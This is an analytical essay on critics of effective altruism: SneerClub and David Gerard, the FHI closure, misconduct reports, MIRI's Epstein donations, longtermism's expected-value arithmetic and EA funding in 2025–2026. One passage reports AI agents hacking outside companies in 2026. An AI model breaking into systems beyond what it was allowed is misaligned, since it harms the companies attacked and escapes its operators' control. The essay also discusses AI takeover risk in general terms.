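SneerClub's regulars enjoyed the closure, but they didn't all think the email had caused it. titotal pointed out that Oxford had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email came out. Another regular offered a "near-completely data-less guess" that the freeze had begun with the pandemic and nobody had seen a reason to lift it. YouKnowWhoTheFuckIAM wondered whether Oxford was bothered more by the institute's harm to the university's reputation than by its ideas.

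Ough's reporting largely supports titotal. The institute's staff needed 308 emails to get one small grant into their account, and they used "the Oxford" as a unit for that much administrative work. The institute forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, and the philosophy faculty had to pay the bill. A senior researcher resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom's management, and the letter reached the faculty. Bostrom says that Oxford told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But the email probably made the institute harder to save, because Bostrom could not contact his colleagues during his suspension and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

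### What TIME and Bloomberg reported

TIME published Charlotte Alter's investigation on 3 February 2023. She interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them, and seven women described misconduct. She corroborated their accounts with other people involved in the incidents, people the women had told soon afterwards, and documents and screenshots from the time. Many of the women asked TIME not to name them, because a small number of people and organisations controlled the best jobs in EA.

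Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, speaking under her own name, said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in a year to recruit her into polyamorous groups and had shamed or pressured her when she refused. When she wrote on the EA Forum in November 2022 that the movement's culture was hostile to women, one commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

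Another woman said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She was surprised to find that she was expected to stay in his home. When she arrived, she said, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

Bloomberg's investigation followed on 7 March and went further into the rationalist scene. Extracts in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, an EA Forum thread, describe a woman whom one rationalist introduced to another as "perfect ratbait". She heard stories about male leaders' behaviour, but her peers treated it as a matter of minor character flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later filed a report with the San Francisco police, accusing an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct. According to passages quoted in a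 LessWrong thread on the same article, people questioned her mental health to discredit her, and she eventually moved to Canada.

Her account suggests how a belief about the far future could affect the way a community handles complaints. If a man's research might help save billions of lives, almost any harm he does to one person looks small in an expected-value calculation. But the calculation leaves out the other researchers who could do his job and the women who leave the field because of him.

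CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people at its events, replied to the TIME article case by case in *EA sexual harassment and abuse*. The team thought one of the accused resembled a man once involved with the rationalists. CEA had banned that man from its events almost five years earlier, and he had since become a critic of EA. The team had known for about a year of concerns about a Bay Area group house, and had decided not to admit one of the house's leaders to future events. It knew nothing of two cases in which women said that, while they were students, men had drawn them into polyamorous relationships. It promised more information soon about the job interview.

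The reply was unusually specific for an organisation under attack, but it also showed how little CEA could do. CEA could keep a man out of a conference, but it did not run the houses where people lived or most of the organisations that hired them. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a Vox article by a member of the movement, called the stories "horrifying and infuriating" and asked whether EA could police itself at all.

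### Power, money and shared houses

Gerard linked to TIME's investigation and asked sarcastically who could have guessed that a subculture built around "making rich men feel good about themselves" would treat women as commodities. He was applying the harsher of SneerClub's two old criticisms of EA to sexual conduct. In Gerard's view, the movement had set out to please wealthy men and so had little reason to restrain them.

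Sonia Joseph, one of the women in TIME's article, compared the Bay Area's hacker houses to "frat houses backed by billions in capital" that no human resources department or parent institution supervised. According to TIME's sources, a lot of professional networking took place in these houses, so a woman who turned down or reported a man there might lose her home, her friends and her chance of a grant. An EA Forum commenter who was otherwise fairly defensive about the movement accepted much of this, and listed as risks group housing, a young and mostly male membership and, above all, the mixing of personal and professional life.

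Gerard's emphasis on wealth fits the cases less well. The man who arranged the job interview had power because he could recommend people for jobs, and nothing in the account suggests that he was rich. Large donors made those jobs possible, but a man can have the same kind of power in a university department or a political campaign without billionaire funding.

### Worse than elsewhere?

Members who defended EA asked how its rate of abuse compared with that of other communities. One told a worried organiser of a school workshop in Denmark that there was "basically no evidence" that EA was much worse than average, and that the rate was the most important fact for parents and teachers to know.

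TIME's investigation can't show whether abuse was more common in EA than elsewhere, because it counts only women whom a reporter found and who agreed to talk. If 3,000 women took part in EA, seven cases would be about one in 430, an absurdly low rate that would make EA safer than almost any workplace. But the defenders had no survey either, so they had no basis for saying that EA was about average.

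Their argument that some of the cases lay partly outside EA was stronger. TIME itself reported that only about a third of the residents of the Bay Area house were effective altruists, though the house regularly hosted EA events. Bloomberg's article was largely about rationalists and AI researchers. But the groups overlapped, which weakened this defence, since a woman who wanted to work on AI safety might need the goodwill of people in all of them.

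The comparison also leaves out much of the complaint. Women can have good reason to distrust a movement with an average rate of harassment if reporting a man could end their careers. In February 2026, AbsurdlyMax's *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* argued that the problem had persisted and rejected the defence that EA was no worse than elsewhere. AbsurdlyMax had written most of the post before reading another member's account of CEA's response to sexual harassment, and felt more strongly afterwards.

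### MIRI and Jeffrey Epstein

That same month, SneerClub returned to TIME's cases because of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who gave money to many scientists. lurker had copied a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky about Epstein's dealings with MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that Epstein had asked for a call during a fundraiser, and that he had tried, without much success, to explain to Epstein why AI alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) is difficult. Colleagues told him that Epstein then offered $300,000. MIRI looked into whether Epstein was "an actual bad guy" or the victim of a witch-hunt, and turned the money down.

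Yudkowsky also disclosed a smaller donation that Epstein did make. In 2009 MIRI, then under an earlier name, was lending its charitable status to an open-source software project, which received $50,000 from Epstein. Yudkowsky said nobody at MIRI noticed the name. He warned that he was writing from memory and that MIRI had not checked his account. He also argued that charities should not routinely investigate their donors, because checks take managers' time and the police are better placed to make them.

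One regular, CinnasVerses, responded by quoting TIME's cases at length, including the job interview and the stay at the man's home. CinnasVerses argued that a community with such stories behind it must at the very least make "utterly clear" that it does not tolerate such behaviour and takes complaints seriously. That is reasonable advice, but the connection to MIRI is weak. Yudkowsky says MIRI refused the large gift, and none of the quoted cases involved Epstein.

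The smaller gift is harder to excuse. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution, and newspapers had covered the case widely, so a quick search of his name in 2009 would have turned it up. Yudkowsky is right that a small charity can't investigate every donor, but by his own account MIRI looked into Epstein only once $300,000 was on offer.

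## What is its case against longtermism and EA money for AI safety, and does it hold?

SneerClub's regulars and David Gerard have arguments against longtermism that don't depend on the scandals. This matters because a longtermist who commits fraud or writes a racist email could still be right about the far future. They object to the size of longtermism's numbers, the guesswork in its probabilities, how EA recruits, and the small circle of people who give and receive EA's money.

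### Ten to the power of 54

In his November 2022 posts, Gerard wrote that longtermists care more about 10^54 "hypothetical future human emulations" running on computers than about people who exist now. He ended *Ineffective altruism* by quoting a social media user who thought anyone devoting their life to 10^54 simulated consciousnesses was "in a cult".

The number comes from Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where it counts years of life, not people. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that spreads through the reachable universe and runs human minds as software. He estimated that it could support at least 10^54 years of simulated life, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. Gerard's head count is therefore a hundred times too high, though his objection would be the same with the correct figure.

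Bostrom then gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^52 × 10^-2 = 10^50 expected lives. Lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would therefore save 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 expected lives, which is 10^21 times a billion. Bostrom's own text gives a multiple of only a hundred billion, far less than his inputs imply, but with either figure this tiny reduction in risk far outweighs saving a billion people alive today.

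*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, develops the complaint by arguing that the number of possible future people outweighs present problems in longtermist calculations. Climate change could kill vast numbers without ending humanity, so longtermists rank it below rogue AI. The essay also points out that the calculation works only if an extra happy person makes the world better. Many readers would reject that premise because they think it matters how well lives go, not how many there are.

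The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the best-known defence in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), and their argument does not need simulated minds. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and ten billion people are born each century, there will be 10^14 future lives. They thought $1 billion of careful spending had at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. The expected gain is 10^14 × 10^-5 = 10^9 lives, or one life per dollar, while saving a life with bed nets costs very roughly $5,000. Greaves and MacAskill denied that acting on such odds is fanatical, since people sensibly wear seat belts against one-in-a-million risks.

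This answers the joke about 10^54, because the argument still works when the number is 10^38 times smaller. It won't persuade readers who see no value in adding people, but a simpler case for AI safety counts only the eight billion people alive now. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on nets saves 200,000 people. Spending the same sum on AI safety would save as many, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 40,000. If the risk is 1 per cent, that means removing only a four-hundredth of it.

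Someone who doesn't care about the far future could find that plausible. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of one in 100,000, the money would save only 80,000 people alive today in expectation, fewer than the nets would. At that rate, AI safety beats malaria work only if future people count, so anyone who leaves them out has to be more optimistic about what the money can do.

### Probabilities that "feel right"

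The regular who answered the career question in the January 2022 thread doubted that the money could do much, and questioned nearly every step of the story about a rogue superintelligence. Drawing on the essayist Maciej Cegłowski, the regular suggested that intelligence might be a set of trade-offs, so there might be no single quantity for a machine to maximise. A cleverer machine might still lose to human numbers and logistics. It might also be unable to improve itself, or to get the labour and materials it would need to kill everybody.

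The regular admitted having little evidence for these doubts but thought the rationalists had no more for their fears, and said the rationalists were plugging in values that "feel right". This matters a great deal for a utilitarian, because a bad guess can lead everyone to work on the wrong problem. The regular wrote that if killer AI is unlikely enough, they should all be working on mass extinction or nuclear weapons instead.

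The same regular worried that a safeguard could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent, citing Bostrom's idea of making everyone wear cameras and microphones so that the police could stop anyone building a civilisation-ending weapon. The regular accepted that Bostrom did not find this attractive in itself, but thought a state with such powers would attract tyrants who might use the weapons anyway.

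A better example, closer to AI safety, is Open Philanthropy's reported $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and its competitors hurried to catch up. The grant was meant to make AI safer but may have brought dangerous AI closer, so donors can't even be sure that their spending lowers the risk. An estimate of one in 100,000 leaves out this possible harm unless someone subtracts it.

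The participant who wanted to pay experts to study such questions could have added that a donor has to put the money somewhere. A donor who gives nothing to AI safety is betting that $1 billion would lower the risk by less than about one in 40,000. That may be a good bet, but nobody has derived it from evidence either.

The regular's advice to work on known problems still has some merit. Malaria researchers can count deaths and find out when they are wrong, but nobody can observe whether AI safety work prevented an extinction. This is a good reason to limit funding for AI safety, though not to eliminate it.

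The regular's prediction has held up less well. "We're nowhere near being able to create any of those things", they wrote, and recommended leaving such things to science fiction writers. Another commenter compared making AI safe to ensuring fair access to a space elevator. The comparison was already poor, because nobody was building a space elevator, while OpenAI and DeepMind had been trying for years to build machines with general intelligence.

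By 2026, companies were using AI agents that carry out long programming jobs with little supervision. That September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, had called for slower development after a spate of AI agents hacking outside companies. Breaking into a company's computers is still a long way from overpowering humanity, and the regular's doubts about manpower and materials remain open. These events don't establish how likely extinction is, but they make it hard to keep treating the subject as science fiction.

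### Bed nets in the window

Gerard attributes EA's interest in AI to the rationalists. In *Ineffective altruism* he wrote that they had more or less captured the movement, whose other branches wanted to make ordinary charity more efficient.

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a different history in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). She argues that EA's leaders cared about AI and existential risk from the start while they talked to the public about poverty, so nobody needed to take EA over. She seems to be the source of the evidence about Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead that a SneerClub regular posted in June 2025.

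Gleiberman followed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum. She also traced grants and recovered deleted web pages. She did not interview anyone, because she expected effective altruists to be more candid with one another than with a researcher.

She argues that vague phrases such as "doing good" let two projects share a name. Recruits join because of the bed nets, she says, and some then pass down a "funnel" towards AI. She quotes MacAskill, who wrote approvingly in 2012 that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and are often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk.

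Gleiberman wrote that when the movement's core members urge one another to take unusual ideas seriously, they mean "one very specific set of unusual ideas". The moderator blakestacey posted that sentence on awful.systems after her abstract, with only the comment "ding ding ding".

Her evidence about the leaders is strong because much of it dates from years before anyone accused them of changing direction. It is weaker for the movement as a whole. She prioritized posts by leaders and committed members, and she places people who join to help the global poor, whom she calls "grassroots effective altruists", on the edge of the movement. A core defined that way is almost bound to care about AI. She also accepts that members sincerely believe they are doing good, and that some deeply involved members still put poverty first.

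It is harder to show that the leaders deceived anyone. Gleiberman herself describes their agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and quotes leaders who complained publicly that people mistook EA for a poverty charity. One EA Forum member replied that the ambiguity comes from the idea of doing the most good, because people with different beliefs about the future will choose different causes. The philosopher Sebo (2024) suggests that EA is "partly esoteric", since people who want to do the most good must often aim at nearer, more specific goals. That may be an honest way to work, but a student who joined to fight malaria and then heard mostly about AI could still feel misled.

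EA's spending suggests that its concern with poverty isn't only for show. In the Giving What We Can memo *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimates where the money went in 2025. The shares are rough, and "catastrophic risk" includes pandemics as well as AI.

| Cause | All effective giving | Coefficient Giving | Everyone except Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
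| Catastrophic risk | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Half of the money therefore went to global health. This contradicts *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (2026), in which the blogger Craig Johnson describes EA as a movement for spending on threats such as rogue AI "rather than on saving the lives of poor people". Even Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved more than $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

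The trend fits Gleiberman's argument better. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But poverty work is growing too. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports $418 million in grants for 2025 in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026 with Coefficient Giving's backing.

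All these totals depend on whose grants count as EA money and when funders publish them. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) first concluded that EA grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing data.

Ordinary members did change their minds. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global poverty dominated the early EA surveys, and that only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings since the surveys first included them. Gleiberman can be right about the founders even though the familiar story of a drift from bed nets to AI is true of many later members.

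### A few rich friends

Gerard and the regulars also complain that the money for AI risk comes from very few people. In *Ineffective altruism*, Gerard writes that the investor Peter Thiel backed MIRI until 2016, followed by two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Ben Delo of BitMEX. A regular on awful.systems who read MIRI's accounts reported that it received $25 million in 2021, including $15.6 million from one anonymous crypto donor and $4.4 million from Buterin. If so, two donors supplied 80 per cent of the year's donations.

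By the same regular's count, MIRI has since raised less than $2 million a year, yet it planned to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its December 2025 fundraiser had a $6 million target and had reached $1.2 million when the regular wrote. Half of that was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn makes grants. The regular concluded that MIRI could not survive in its present form on small gifts from ordinary rationalists, and the figures support this.

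The regular was angrier about pay, and reported that MIRI's executive compensation had risen from $1.3 million to $3.1 million in 2024, when it spent only $280,000 on grants and $34,000 on a conference. "What are they doing with all that money?" the regular asked. The rise needs explaining, but it may not mean that anyone's salary more than doubled. American charities report the pay of their officers, directors and key employees as one total, which also goes up when a charity lists more people.

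A short list of donors doesn't prove favouritism, because a rich man who fears AI will naturally fund people who work on it. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), Tallinn's fund gave out $34 million that year, 86 per cent of it for AI, which is unsurprising given his views.

The lack of outside checks is more worrying. Donors who care about malaria can read GiveWell's published research, but Moore reports that Founders Pledge is the only comparable evaluator covering AI risk. Most donors must therefore trust grantmakers from the same small community as the applicants.

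Gerard said that the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, is "literally a more effective charity than MIRI", and he recommended saying so to infuriate effective altruists. The example suits that purpose because Peter Singer had used Make-A-Wish to show how donors spend thousands of dollars on one child's happy day when the same money could save a life elsewhere.

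MIRI's planned budget of $8 million would save about 1,600 lives if it were spent on bed nets. To do as much good for people now alive, MIRI would have to lower the chance of human extinction by one in five million. Nobody could detect a change that small, or rule out that MIRI had increased the risk. MIRI's leaders concluded in 2020 that their main research programme had largely failed, and the organisation has since turned to public persuasion. Gerard could fairly say that Make-A-Wish does more demonstrable good than MIRI, but he can't know that it does more good overall.

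### Is sneering working?

A Lightcone staff member complained that Open Philanthropy avoided anything with "unacceptable reputational costs" for Dustin Moskovitz and could use his money for almost no "rationality community building". Gerard found the passage, and a regular on awful.systems told the others to keep whistleblowing and sneering because it was working.

Moskovitz gave some of his own reasons in an essay on Medium in February 2024. He objected to people who use "cognitive decoupling", the habit of judging an idea apart from its context, as an excuse to explore eugenics. He also thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was unreasonably confident that AI would soon bring disaster, and that utilitarianism can lead to ugly places. Another regular found a deleted EA Forum post in which Moskovitz described his concerns as moral, not reputational. But he also cared about reputation, and told the forum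 that EA might have more than one big foundation to negotiate with if its brand were not "so toxic".

SneerClub's regulars had been making several of these complaints for years, but there is no sign that Moskovitz got them from the forum. His essay quotes the rationalist writer Julia Galef several times, so he evidently knew the movement's literature. He could also have read about FTX, the Bostrom email and the abuse allegations in the news. This is a guess, but Gerard or Émile Torres may have influenced him through journalists who read them.

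If sneering worked, its effect was narrow. Moskovitz's foundation stopped funding the rationalists' community and then more than doubled its spending on AI safety, the cause the regulars liked least.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 EA gained much more powerful critics. After the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Donald Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax", he said, according to Scribner.

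Within days a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo quote its author's charge that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains the attacks as a way to discredit wider public worry about AI before it led to legislation. The worry did extend beyond EA. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

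The adviser shares SneerClub's scorn for AI doom but agrees with it on little else. The adviser's complaint about "foreigners over citizens" is aimed at malaria nets, which SneerClub regulars had told the newcomer were the decent part of EA.

Left-wing critics also attacked effective altruism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. This is the harsher of SneerClub's two old criticisms, and it applies better to a donor like Sam Bankman-Fried than to a teacher who gives a tenth of her salary to GiveWell.

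Torres was more concerned about what EA would do next. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warned on 18 September that the AI company Anthropic would soon go public, sending "billions and billions of dollars" to EA. Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies belonging to the movement, and his sister Daniela, its president, says she doesn't identify with the term. But Scribner notes that TIME found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei's husband also once ran Open Philanthropy.

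A large flow of money is therefore plausible, though its size depends on how many shareholders give and how much. Many of them may favour AI safety, since they chose to work at a company that talks about it constantly. If they divided their gifts as Coefficient Giving did in 2025, about $500 million of every $1 billion would go to catastrophic risks and $350 million to global health, which would be enough to save about 70,000 lives at $5,000 each.
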